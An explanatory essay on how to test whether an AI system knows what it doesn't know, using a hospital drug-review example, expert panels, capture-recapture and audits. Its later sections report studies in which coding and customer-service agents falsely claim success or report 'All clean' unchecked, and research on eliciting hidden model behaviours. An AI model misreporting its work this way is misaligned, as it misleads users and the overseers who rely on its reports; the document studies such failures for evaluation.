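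A model's spread of answers provably can't separate real variation in the right answer from the model's ignorance. Suppose a model gives each of two drugs a 50% probability of being the right answer. Its output would be the same whether each drug is right half the time, which leaves the model nothing to learn, or one drug is always right and the model doesn't know which. Comparing several models has a similar weakness. If one model always names "heat" as a component of the fire triangle, another always names "fuel" and a third always names "oxygen", they disagree as much as possible, but together they cover the right answers in equal shares.

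Tomov and colleagues estimated how probability should divide among the right answers by counting how often each fact appears in Wikipedia. For a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions supporting Elsa and 91 supporting Anna, so the target was 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. They defined a model's ignorance as how far its probabilities were from the target. The score below is the chance that, given two questions, a measure assigns more uncertainty to the one where the model is further from the target. Guessing scores 0.5. Each range covers six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, except in the model-disagreement row, which uses groups of three models.

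| Measure | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several (MAQA) | Several (AmbigQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in meaning across repeated answers | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues' repeated prompts | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Disagreement between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Probe of hidden representations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

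Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues designed their method for questions with several answers, but it performed no better than the other measures. The probes also did poorly, although their task was harder than in the work of Ahdritz and colleagues, whose probes predicted only whether a larger model would be confident about the next word. On the most ambiguous questions, several measures wrongly showed more uncertainty when the model was closer to its target.

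These results depend on an odd definition of ignorance. A model that always answers "Elsa" is correct every time, but it counts as ignorant because it never says "Anna". Wikipedia's counts also measure how often people write about something, so metformin may get more mentions than a newer drug only because it is older. Tomov and colleagues got similar targets from other collections of text, which shows that the counts are stable but not that a well-informed model ought to match them. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on Wikipedia, and it is the stronger reason to distrust consistency on open questions, which make up most of a safety review.

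### Must the hospital name its decision first?

Paplhám and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which decision an uncertainty estimate is meant to support, rather than rely on a general notion of a model's ignorance. The hospital would need one test for deciding when to override the system and another for deciding which patients to study next, and perhaps a different method for each.

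Even if the other tests are treated as poor guides to regret, regret does not provide a single general measure of ignorance, because it changes with the penalty for mistakes. Suppose 90% of annotators call a photograph a cat, and a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 55%. If only the final label matters, the regret is zero, since "cat" is still the best guess. If the probability matters, as it does under the Brier score, the regret is considerable. On CIFAR-10H, rankings under different penalties correlated with one another at only 0.25 to 0.44, and the Evidential networks fell from first place to thirteenth when the Brier score replaced a logarithmic penalty. The hospital has to know what it will use the answer for before it can choose the penalty.

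But people want a gap report because they don't yet know what they will have to decide. When the hospital commissioned its review, the only decision it had in mind was whether to stock the drug. An entry saying that the system hadn't searched the regulator's archive might lead the hospital to call the regulator, test patients' livers or warn doctors about the antifungal. Nobody could have named those decisions in advance without already suspecting a liver problem. The proxy tests don't help either, because they all start from an image or question that somebody has supplied.

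This objection seems right about gap reports, but it doesn't make the proxy tests interchangeable. It does suggest that describing gaps in words has an advantage over scoring them. A cardiologist planning check-ups and a researcher planning a trial can both use the statement "No trial followed patients for more than a year", and each can decide how much it matters. A single uncertainty score already includes some judgement of how much the gaps matter. The system must still choose which gaps to list, and as with the pharmacologist's choice, the best selection depends on the reader.

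A tester could therefore list a dozen very different decisions a hospital might face and grade the same gap report separately for each. If one system scores best on nearly all of them, it is a reasonable choice for a decision nobody has thought of yet. If the ranking changes with every decision, as it did between Deep Ensemble and SWAG, the hospital has no grounds for calling any system the best at assessing its own ignorance.

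## What can a panel of experts establish?

Grading a gap report for a dozen different decisions requires subject experts, whose judgement has to take the place of an answer key. Medical researchers have long relied on judgement in this way, because many diseases have no test that is always right. They compare a new test for such a disease with a reference standard, the best available judgement of who is ill, knowing that it may be wrong. A panel of experts can confirm many of the gaps a system reports and name others it left out. But the panel can't find gaps that every member misses, and agreement among the members doesn't show how many of those there are.

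### Testing a test without the truth

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reviewed 209 articles on how to evaluate a medical test when the perfect reference test is missing or doesn't exist. They found 51 statistical methods for studies in which only some patients have had the perfect test, and four for studies that have to combine several imperfect tests.

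Panel diagnosis is the closest of these to grading a gap report. A group of experts reads each patient's history and test results and decides whether the patient has the disease. A composite reference standard replaces the experts' discussion with a fixed rule, such as counting a patient as infected if either a culture or a genetic test finds the microbe. The rule treats every patient alike and anyone can reapply it, but it can't account for anything its author left out. The hospital could write a similar rule that counts a gap as real if the retrieval log confirms it or if two librarians look for the evidence and find none.

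Latent class analysis estimates each test's accuracy from how often the tests agree, without knowing which patients have the disease. Three yes-or-no tests can give eight patterns of results. The shares of patients with each pattern add up to 100%, so only seven of the shares are independent. The model also has seven unknowns: how common the disease is, how often each test detects it in the sick, and how often each test is negative in the healthy. If the tests' errors are independent, the seven shares are generally just enough to work out all seven unknowns.

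*Latent Class Analysis of Noninvasive Methods and Liver Biopsy* applies the method to four tests for liver damage in people with hepatitis C. For cirrhosis (severe scarring), the model estimated that a biopsy detected only 30% of cases, while a scan that measures liver stiffness detected 92%. If those estimates are right, a researcher who treated the biopsy as the truth would count most of the scan's correct detections as false alarms.

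But the estimate depends on the tests' mistakes being unrelated. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that they are often related, because different tests may measure the same substance, or all of them may do worse on mild cases. If the other three liver tests shared a mistake, the model would treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy and count the biopsy's disagreement as error. Statisticians have built models that allow for shared mistakes, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which several such models fitted the data well and still gave different estimates of the tests' accuracy.

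The remaining method is discrepancy analysis, in which patients get a further test only when the new test and the reference disagree. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that experts usually advise against it because its estimates are biased. If the new test and the reference are wrong in the same way, the patient gets no further test and the error goes undetected. Similarly, a tester who investigated only the differences between the system's gap report and the pharmacologist's list could miss the liver injuries, which might appear in neither.

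### How medical panels work

In *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (2013), Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues examined 81 studies that relied on panels. Of the 63 that gave the number of experts, 29 used two, 18 used three, and the largest panel had nine. Bertens and colleagues think these panels are small, since researchers turn to a panel only when the diagnosis isn't straightforward. Only 29 of the 81 studies explained how the panel handled disagreements, and only 17 gave a figure for how well its judgements agreed. Key information about methods was missing from 67 studies (83%), and reporting didn't improve over the years.

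Later work suggests that little has changed. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a review of 318 studies, found a median of three experts per panel. A quarter of the studies used two or fewer, and 97 evaluated a software tool, such as an AI system. In *The LEADING guideline*, Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2025) drew up 20 reporting standards for expert panels and checked 30 published studies against them. On average, a study left out a third of what the standards call for.

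### Listing gaps before reading the report

Suppose the pharmacologist and two colleagues read the system's gap report before thinking about the drug themselves. It lists ten plausible gaps, and they may feel little need to look for an eleventh. Their own list then mostly repeats the system's, so the system scores well. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias, because the result of the test under study helps decide the diagnosis used to judge that test. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, warn that it can make a test look more accurate than it is, and hold that a panel must not see the result of the test it is judging. Yet in Bertens and colleagues' review, 21 of the 53 studies that addressed the point gave the panel all the available data.

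Hiding the result can also cause mistakes, because it may contain information that the panel needs. Two of the studies in the review used staged unblinding. The panel made a diagnosis without the result, then saw it and decided again. A panel judging a gap report could work in much the same order:

1. Each expert gets the hospital's request and the drug review without its gap report. Working alone, the expert lists the gaps that would matter to the hospital.
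2. An assistant merges these lists with the system's, rewrites every entry in the same style, and adds a few false ones, such as "No trial measured blood pressure."
3. Each expert rates every entry for whether it is true, how much it matters, and whether the system should have known about the gap, under a standard that the tester has stated.
4. The experts discuss the entries on which they disagree. If they still disagree, they vote or consult another expert, whichever the tester chose in advance.
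5. Some months later, they rate a sample of the entries again without seeing their earlier ratings.

Writing all the entries in the same style keeps the experts from favouring or marking down the machine's entries, and including false entries reveals any expert who accepts whatever sounds plausible. It also matters that the experts rate the entries alone first, since panel members influence one another, which can make their ratings better or worse.

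Suppose the experts' combined lists contain 12 real gaps and the gap report contains 10 entries, of which five match. The system has found five of the panel's 12 gaps, or 42%. The experts then review the system's other five entries, accepting three and rejecting two. There are now 15 accepted gaps, and the system found eight of them, or 53%. A tester should report both figures, because the 42% leaves out the three gaps that the system found and the panel overlooked, while the 53% is measured against an answer key that the system helped write.

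All this takes a lot of the experts' time. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for a disorder of the tube between the nose and the ear, divided six experts into two panels to reduce each expert's workload. It gave 20 of the patients to both panels to check whether the panels agreed. The experts did not see the results of the tests under study, except for one test that clinics already used routinely.

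A panel can also wait for more evidence. *Symptom checkers*, a paper on software that advises people about their symptoms, describes a "delayed-type reference standard", in which clinicians follow patients for a set time before deciding what was wrong with them. The hospital's experts could meet again after a year. If the regulator has published the liver injuries by then, the experts will learn that both they and the system missed those injuries.

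### What agreement measures

Two experts can agree often by chance, so a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that their ratings are reliable. If each accepts 90 of 100 entries, they would agree on about 82 even if they chose at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If these experts agree on 90 entries, kappa is (90 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.44. If each had accepted only 50 entries, chance would produce about 50 agreements, and agreeing on 90 would give a kappa of 0.8.

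Kappa works for ratings but not for the lists the experts write at the start, because it requires the number of items both experts rejected, and nobody can count the gaps that neither expert thought of. The tester can only measure how much of one expert's list also appears on another's, and that overlap can be misleading.

Suppose there are 100 real gaps and each of three experts misses 30. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of the gaps. Now suppose none of the experts can see 20 of the gaps, perhaps because they have all read only the published trials, and each independently misses 12.5% of the other 80. Each expert still misses 30 gaps, but the panel as a whole now misses those 20 and a fraction of one more, or about 20%.

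| Who lists the gap | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| All three experts | 34 | 54 |
| Two experts | 44 | 23 |
| One expert | 19 | 3 |
| Nobody | 3 | 20 |

The tester never sees the bottom row. When the experts' misses are independent, 70% of any expert's list also appears on a given colleague's. With the shared blind spot, 87.5% does, so the panel that misses far more looks more reliable. Its lists match what three experts would write if there were only 80 gaps and each expert independently found 87.5% of them. A statistical model based on independent misses would fit these lists perfectly and estimate that the panel had missed less than one gap.

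A system that learned from the same journals as the experts will probably miss the same gaps they do. Suppose there are 100 gaps and the experts can see 80 of them. If the system lists 70 of those 80 and none of the other 20, the panel will score it at about 88%, although it has found only 70% of all the gaps.

Adding more experts of the same kind would hardly help. A fourth expert as good as the other three but with the same blind spot would still leave about 20 gaps unlisted. An outsider who finds only half the gaps of every kind would reduce that number to about 10. For the liver injuries, the outsider might be someone from the regulator's office or an expert who searches the underlying records for omissions.

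### Weighting the experts

A tester who can't count what the experts miss can still check how well they judge things that are already known. In the method named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first answer questions whose answers the tester knows. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value 50% of the time, and below the high value 95% of the time.

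Cooke's method then calculates the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. This probability is the expert's calibration score. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 questions, about 18 of the answers should fall between the low and high values. A well-calibrated expert's ranges would contain 10 or fewer of the answers less than once in 100,000 attempts. The method multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so an expert can't earn a high weight just by giving very wide ranges. Experts whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off get no weight.

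The hospital could test the experts with questions such as how many of 40 trials measured liver enzymes, and use the resulting weights to combine their estimates of how many patients in 10,000 will suffer a liver injury. But the weights would be a poor guide to which gaps belong on the list, because somebody has already looked up the answer to every test question, and such questions will tend to favour experts who know the published trials. The regulator's archivist might do badly on them, and colleagues with more weight could then vote down her entry about liver injuries. It seems safer to keep every expert's entries on the list and use the weights only for numerical estimates.

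Peer prediction doesn't need questions with known answers. Dražen Prelec proposed its best-known form, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the other experts will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted.

Suppose the hospital asks 50 pharmacologists whether the drug can injure the liver when patients take it with the antifungal. Five have read the regulator's archive and answer yes. They know how obscure the archive is, so they predict that 10% of the group will say yes. The other 45 answer no and predict that 2% will say yes. The geometric average of the predictions for "yes" is about 2.3%, but 10% of the group gave that answer. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, which is about 1.4 for "yes" and slightly less than zero for "no". The method therefore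 favors "yes", the correct answer, while a simple vote would have gone 45 to 5 for "no".

Prelec showed that answering honestly is each expert's best strategy if the others do too. The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen, so the original version doesn't suit a panel of three, though later versions allow smaller groups. The score also rewards sincere answers even when they are false. Five people who had heard the same false rumour would answer yes, expect few others to agree, and score just as well as if the rumour were true. The hospital should therefore treat a surprisingly common answer as a reason to ask those who gave it for their evidence. The method would also have missed the liver injuries if nobody had asked about the liver.

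### Questions that nobody has answered

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to judge AI models' answers to questions that have no known answer. They began with about three million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They kept 500 that were at least two years old and seemed clear, difficult and possible to answer. Experts don't have time to read every model's answer to every question, so other models, called validators, screen the answers first, and people check the ones that pass.

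Nie and colleagues tested the validators on 500 questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from experts in many fields. The most precise validator repeatedly checked each answer for relevance, logic and correctness, and passed it only if two different models approved. Only 40% of the answers it passed were right. The published percentages imply that it passed 40 answers, of which 16 were right, and rejected another 49 that were also right. Its overall accuracy was 85.4%, but rejecting every answer would have scored 87%, because only 65 of the 500 answers were right.

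Simpler validators overrated answers from their own model and from others by the same company. They also disagreed about which model was best, with four models coming first under at least one of the six validators. Nie and colleagues conclude that validators can't produce a ranking without human checks.

Human reviewers also judged answers to 25 of the unsolved questions. They agreed with the validator on every answer by OpenAI's o3, but only because both rejected all 25. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, they agreed with it 92% of the time. The validator passed three of those answers and the reviewers passed one, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.47.

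On the full set, o3-pro had the highest pass rate in the 2025 paper, at 15%. Across all the models, 144 questions had at least one answer that passed. By late September 2025, people had checked 91 of these questions and found correct answers to 10, or 11%, far below the 40% that the best validator achieved on questions with known answers. The true share may be somewhat higher, because wrong answers are easier to confirm than right ones and so are overrepresented in the checked sample. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the validator did not detect.

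In June 2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page listed nine models. GPT-5 had the highest pass rate, at 17.6%, but no verified answers, and the number of solved questions was still 10. GPT-5's 88 passing answers could still be correct, since people may not have checked them. The list also includes no models released in 2026, so it is better evidence of a shortage of checkers than of what current models can do.

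UQ suggests that judges without an answer key can discard many wrong answers, but that an expert still has to check the answers they approve. Gap reports are harder to judge than these answers because a validator can reject an answer for a single invented reference or faulty step, while an omission leaves nothing in the text to fault. UQ also ranks models only by how many questions they have solved, so a model gets no credit for abstaining.

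## What does comparison with an independent audit show?

An auditor goes back to the underlying material and searches for what the system missed, whereas a panel judges only the gaps that its members think of or are shown. Three experts might agree that nobody has reported liver injuries from the blood-pressure drug, but an auditor would ask the regulator for its reports and read the scanned letters. Comparing the auditor's list with the gap report shows confirmed gaps that the system left out. It is much harder to say how many gaps the auditor and the system both missed.

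### Comparing two lists

The comparison works only if neither list influences the other, so the tester might proceed like this:

1. Save the gap report with its date, its retrieval log and a note of the tools the system had, so that nobody can improve it later.
2. Give the auditor the hospital's request and access to the sources, but not the gap report or any notes the system made.
3. Ask two people who wrote neither list to decide separately which entries describe the same gap.
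4. Have a third person settle the disputed matches, using rules written before anyone saw the lists. This person also checks the entries that appear on only one list and sets aside any that the sources can neither confirm nor refute.
5. Count the gaps that both found, those that only the system found and those that only the auditor found. The number that neither has found so far stays blank.

Matching the system's entries to the auditor's takes more judgement than it seems to. If the system writes "No trial lasted more than a year" and the auditor writes "Effects on the heart after long use are unknown", these may or may not describe the same gap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared similar lists, the criticisms in human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Forty-five scientists rated the 2,960 separate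 criticisms. On one measure, a human reviewer raised 25.8% of the points that another human had raised, but on another, pairs of human reviewers overlapped by only 3.1%. A tester who chose the measure after seeing the lists could therefore make the same system look thorough or careless.

### Estimating what neither list contains

Suppose the gap report lists 40 real gaps, the audit finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The system listed two thirds of the gaps the auditor found. If it also listed two thirds of all the gaps, the total would be 60. The two lists together contain 50 different gaps, so 10 would be on neither.

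This method, called capture-recapture, was first used to count animals. A biologist tags the animals caught one day, releases them, and counts the tagged ones in a later catch. The estimated total is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of animals in both. Here that is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. According to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018), researchers have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in a program and the number of articles on a topic. The arithmetic is the same as for planted gaps, with the auditor's findings in place of the planted gaps.

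Now suppose there are another 30 gaps that neither method could detect, perhaps because the evidence is in the manufacturer's private files. The total is then 90, and the system has listed 44% of the gaps, not 67%. But the tester still sees 40, 30 and 20, so the estimate stays at 60.

Studying the two lists more closely wouldn't expose the error. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, explain that every such estimate needs an assumption about how the items on the lists relate to the items missing from all of them, and that the data can't test this assumption. Models with different assumptions can fit the lists equally well and give totals that differ by any amount. When nobody can justify an assumption for the particular case, they advise against producing an estimate.

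The calculation above assumes that the auditor's success with a gap has no bearing on the system's. Of the gaps that the auditor found, the system listed 20 and missed 10, which is odds of 2 to 1. Of the gaps that the auditor missed, the system listed 20, and nobody knows how many it missed. A tester can show how much hangs on the assumption by trying different odds for the gaps that the auditor missed:

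| System's odds of listing a gap the auditor missed | Gaps on neither list | Gaps in all | Share the system listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 5 | 55 | 73% |
| 2 to 1 | 10 | 60 | 67% |
| 1 to 1 | 20 | 70 | 57% |
| 1 to 2 | 40 | 90 | 44% |
| 1 to 5 | 100 | 150 | 27% |

If the odds are 2 to 1, the total number of gaps could still range from about 50 to 70 by chance, but that range is small compared with the spread in the table. The lower rows seem more realistic when the system and the auditor have read the same published trials and so share blind spots.

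Adding a second auditor, and so a third list, helps only partly. *drpop* (2021) notes that with just two lists and no other information about the items, the total can't be worked out without assuming some lack of dependence between the lists. A common model for three lists lets any two of them depend on each other, but assumes that this dependence is equally strong among items on the third list and items missing from it. Thirty gaps that nobody can detect would break that assumption too, and again the data would not show it.

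The estimate can also be too high. To find more omissions, a tester might sensibly use the retrieval log to send the auditor to places the system never searched. The lists might then share only 5 gaps, and the formula would give a total of 240. An audit aimed at finding as many omissions as possible is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many there are. It would be better to draw records at random from a defined collection, such as the regulator's archive, and have the auditor read those thoroughly. The share of the resulting gaps that the system had listed would be a fair estimate of its coverage of that archive, whatever kinds of gap the system tends to notice, but the estimate would not apply to gaps elsewhere.

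A hospital could save money by having another AI model do the audit, but a model that resembles the system will tend to repeat its findings, which lowers the estimated total and makes the system look better. In Kim and colleagues' study, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for pairs of humans on the same measure. Some of that overlap may come from the instructions, which limited each AI review to five criticisms and may have led every model to pick the most obvious faults. Using an AI auditor alongside a human one is more attractive, because about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review.

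### Asking the same system again and again

A tester without an auditor can have the system write its gap report many times, then use Good-Turing estimation to estimate how likely the next entry is to name a new gap. If 20 reports contain 200 entries in all, and 10 of the gaps appear only once, the estimated chance is 10/200, or 5%. A gap that appears only once could easily have been missed, so many such gaps suggest that others were missed.

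Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a refined version of the method to estimate how many mathematical theorems a model could name. They asked ChatGPT-4o 30,000 times to name 20 theorems and checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites. The model named 702 different theorems, and the method estimated that it would name 1,189 in total if they kept asking for another hundred times as long. Such long extrapolations are unreliable. For the small model Mistral-7B, the method estimated 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 diseases of every kind, which is impossible.

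For a gap report, the method would estimate how many more gaps the system might list if someone kept asking. This is useful because a gap that appears in one report out of twenty is one the system can identify but usually omits. But the liver injuries would not affect the estimate if the system never opened the archive.

### When researchers check a system's account of itself

Most comparisons between AI systems' reports of their own failings and an independent check cover failed tasks and wrong answers. *Measuring What AI Models Know*, a pre-registered preprint, put ten science questions to six AI products in three separate runs, for a total of 180 answers. The models graded their own answers, which were also scored independently at 0, 0.5 or 1. Out of ten points, Claude overrated itself by an average of 0.33, and Grok underrated itself by an average of 7.5. DeepSeek overrated itself by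 0.5 in the first run, underrated itself by 3.5 in the second and overrated itself by 2.5 in the third, although its answers were equally good each time.

However, the models graded themselves after seeing the correct answers, so the test shows whether a model can mark its work against a key, not whether it knew beforehand what it didn't know. *Self-Audit Calibration Governs Architectural Effectiveness in Semi-Determinate Domains*, a companion manuscript by Pandit, Pandit and Pandit, appears to describe the same 180 runs. Its second scorer was one of the co-authors. The preprint reports no significant difference in answer quality between the models (*p* = 0.13), but the manuscript reports a significant one (*p* = 0.026). The ranking deserves little weight because the test had only ten questions and these results conflict.

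Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, came closer to a real audit because they checked agents' reports against the records. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software for a developer and usually ends by reporting what it did. Yang and colleagues drew 435 such reports from randomly chosen programming sessions. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and the log of the agent's actions, and another verified the judgements. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it could support.

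Such a claim can conceal a gap, as happened in a separate set of cases where users challenged the agent and it backed down. In one case, the agent ran a tool that checks code for faults but kept only the line of output confirming that the check had run. It then reported "All clean" without knowing whether the tool had found any faults. In an honest gap report, the agent would have said that it didn't know.

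Yang and colleagues also tried to automate the audit with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of those the human annotators had marked. Giving it a procedure based on the kinds of error they had already catalogued raised this to 87% and reduced false alarms. A checklist evidently helps an auditor with the kinds of error it covers.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with the state of a database. The agents handled simulated customer-service requests, such as changing a flight, and failed 1,730 of 9,876 attempts. In 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, the agent told the customer that it had succeeded. In telecoms the figure was 3%, and in 79% of the failures there the agent admitted that it couldn't finish. The simulated telecoms customer could check the result,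 and Advani suggests that this kept false claims down. But telecoms was the only setting where the customer could do this, so something else about those tasks could explain the difference.

Advani then asked five language models to judge from the transcripts whether the agents had succeeded. Even with the full task specification, no judge separated false successes from real ones with an AUC above 0.65. The judges tended to label a run successful when its closing message was confident. Like the hospital, they had only the text, and the evidence of success or failure was in the database.

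The records of a run often show that the system came across a problem but left it out of its conclusions. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes a 210-step run in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked on an expense claim. At step 124 it noticed that a bill had the wrong date and planned to correct it. It later claimed success, but the final check failed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In 72% of the failed runs it examined, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. So in about 63% of the failures, an auditor could have found evidence in the system's own records that no agent had acted on.

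Work on getting models to confess relies on faults that the researchers introduced. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained small add-ons that make a model describe a hidden behaviour, such as giving harmful advice only on one topic. Their method detected all seven behaviours they tested, while an earlier method missed some and reported others that weren't there. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes when asked. The model also tended to confess when it had been pursuing a hidden objective, which is encouraging because nobody had trained it to admit that. In both cases the researchers knew what the model should confess, as they do with planted gaps.

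None of these studies audited an open-ended gap report. They checked grades, claims of success or confessions, all concerning things the researchers had already chosen. Kim and colleagues compared open-ended lists, but of faults in other people's papers. How much of its own ignorance a system would list, and how much an auditor would then add, remains unmeasured.

### What an auditor needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of outside audits for the companies that build the most capable AI. These audits would cover a company's safety and security practices. That is a much larger job than checking one gap report, but the auditor of a gap report needs many of the same things.

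The most basic is access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see non-public material, such as model internals and governance records, and to interview staff. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception. Current practice reaches the lowest level at best, and the top two aren't yet feasible. In the hospital's case, an auditor who had to trust a log edited by the system's vendor might conclude that the system never received the regulator's letters, when it had read them and left them out.

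Even an honest vendor may not have the whole record. Neumann and Singh point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that different organisations often run different parts of an AI system, and each generally sees only the parts it manages. For example, one company might supply the model and another the search service, while the vendor adds a filter that discards scanned documents. An auditor who tested the model alone would find that it reports liver injuries whenever it receives the letters. An auditor who saw only the finished review would notice that the injuries were missing but couldn't tell why.

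Access to the system's log and notes can also spoil the comparison, because an auditor who reads them will tend to list the gaps recorded there. The tester could withhold the log from the first auditor and give it to a second only after the first has handed in a list.

An auditor can be independent in two senses, and one doesn't guarantee the other. Brundage and colleagues use the word to mean freedom from commercial and political influence. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when moving between auditing and the industry, and they would use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. Capture-recapture requires statistical independence, meaning that the auditor doesn't tend to miss the same gaps as the system. An outside firm with no ties to the vendor might still search only PubMed, as the system did. A vendor's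 employee who once worked in the regulator's archive might find gaps the system missed, but has a reason not to report them.

Audits also take time. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours on their 2,960 ratings, or about nine and a half minutes each. At that pace, a specialist would need about eight hours to judge the 50 gaps in the earlier example, not counting the time spent searching for them. The system may change in the meantime, and Brundage and colleagues warn that findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every audit state the conditions under which its conclusions hold. For a gap report, these would include the model version and the databases the system could reach.

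### Incidents as late evidence

Sometimes people discover a gap because someone is hurt. After Ellen Roche died in the hexamethonium study, investigators found articles that the original search had missed, and the illnesses left out of the 1978 report became public. The investigation after such an incident is an unplanned audit, often with more people and better access to records than a hospital could arrange in advance.

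But incidents reveal only gaps that do harm, and only when someone connects the harm to the gap. If nobody tested the drug in people over 90 and it turns out to be safe for them, no incident will expose the omission. If the drug injures a heavy drinker's liver, the doctor may blame the alcohol. Data on coding agents have a similar bias. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 programming sessions but counts only the problems that developers corrected in the conversation, so it misses the many small faults they fix themselves without comment. The same bias probably affects Yang and colleagues' challenged cases, 69% of which involved overstated success, because a user soon notices that a repair hasn't worked but may never question a wrong explanation of why something broke.

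Judging a system by incidents also underrates good gap reports. Suppose ten gaps could each injure a patient, and the system lists eight of them. If the hospital acts on all eight, the only injuries come from the two the system missed. An evaluator who looked only at incidents would find that the system had listed none of the gaps that caused injuries, even though it had listed 80% of the dangerous ones.

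Brundage and colleagues propose that a serious incident should trigger a new review. If the tester saved the original gap report, the hospital can check whether the system had listed the gap and nobody acted on it. The hospital can also compare later discoveries with the capture-recapture estimate, which in the earlier example was that 10 gaps were on neither list. If incidents expose 15 such gaps that already existed at the time of the audit, the estimate was too low. It may have been too low even if incidents expose only two, because patients with slow damage to their heart valves might not see a doctor for years.

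## Does a good score show self-knowledge or learned caution?

The sentence "Some relevant trials may be missing, and the long-term effects are unknown" is nearly always right at the end of a drug-safety review. A system that adds it to every review can match several of the gaps listed by a pharmacologist or an auditor without having noticed anything about the drug. To find out whether a gap report depends on what the system lacks, a tester also has to see what it writes when the gap isn't there.

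### Files with nothing taken out

Suppose the pharmacologist prepares 100 files, each with one trial report removed, and 100 matched files that still contain the report. System A flags a missing trial in 80 of the incomplete files, but also in 78 of the matched ones. System B flags one in 60 of the incomplete files and 10 of the matched ones.

A's reports are barely more accurate than random picks, although A looks better than B on the incomplete files alone. A makes 158 reports and 80 are right, but picking 158 of the 200 files at random would find 79 of the missing trials on average. B makes 70 reports and 60 are right, compared with 35 for random picks. The table shows the chance that a trial is missing after the hospital has read the gap report.

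| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all files are incomplete, system reports a gap | 51% | 86% |
| Half of all files are incomplete, system reports none | 48% | 31% |
| One file in ten is incomplete, system reports a gap | 10% | 40% |
| One file in ten is incomplete, system reports none | 9% | 5% |

The hospital learns almost nothing from A's reports. Even the difference between 80 and 78 may be luck, since a tester would need more than 6,000 files of each kind to reliably detect a difference that small.

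A matched file is complete only in that it contains the trial report the pharmacologist removed from its twin. It will lack many other things, so she should count only entries about that trial and treat a vague entry such as "some trials may be missing" the same way in both files.

Standard caveats can still be useful. If most new drugs lack data on pregnancy, a reminder to check will often help a doctor. But a hospital could print the same reminder without using an AI system, so giving it doesn't show that the system knows what it doesn't know.

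### Models that nearly always say yes

The same problem affects tests that ask a model whether it knows an answer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew each answer. The simplest score is how often the model's yes or no matches whether it answered correctly. Park and colleagues prefer d′, which compares how often a model says yes when it is right with how often it says yes when it is wrong. It converts both rates to positions on a bell curve and takes the distance between them. Equal rates give zero, and Park and colleagues treat 1 as moderate. System A would score 0.07 and System B 1.53.

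| Model | Accuracy | Agreement | Said yes when right | Said yes when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 90.7% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 81.9% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

The two "said yes" columns follow from the published rates. Gemini has the highest agreement and the lowest d′. All three models would have had higher agreement by saying yes to every question, because agreement would then have equalled accuracy.

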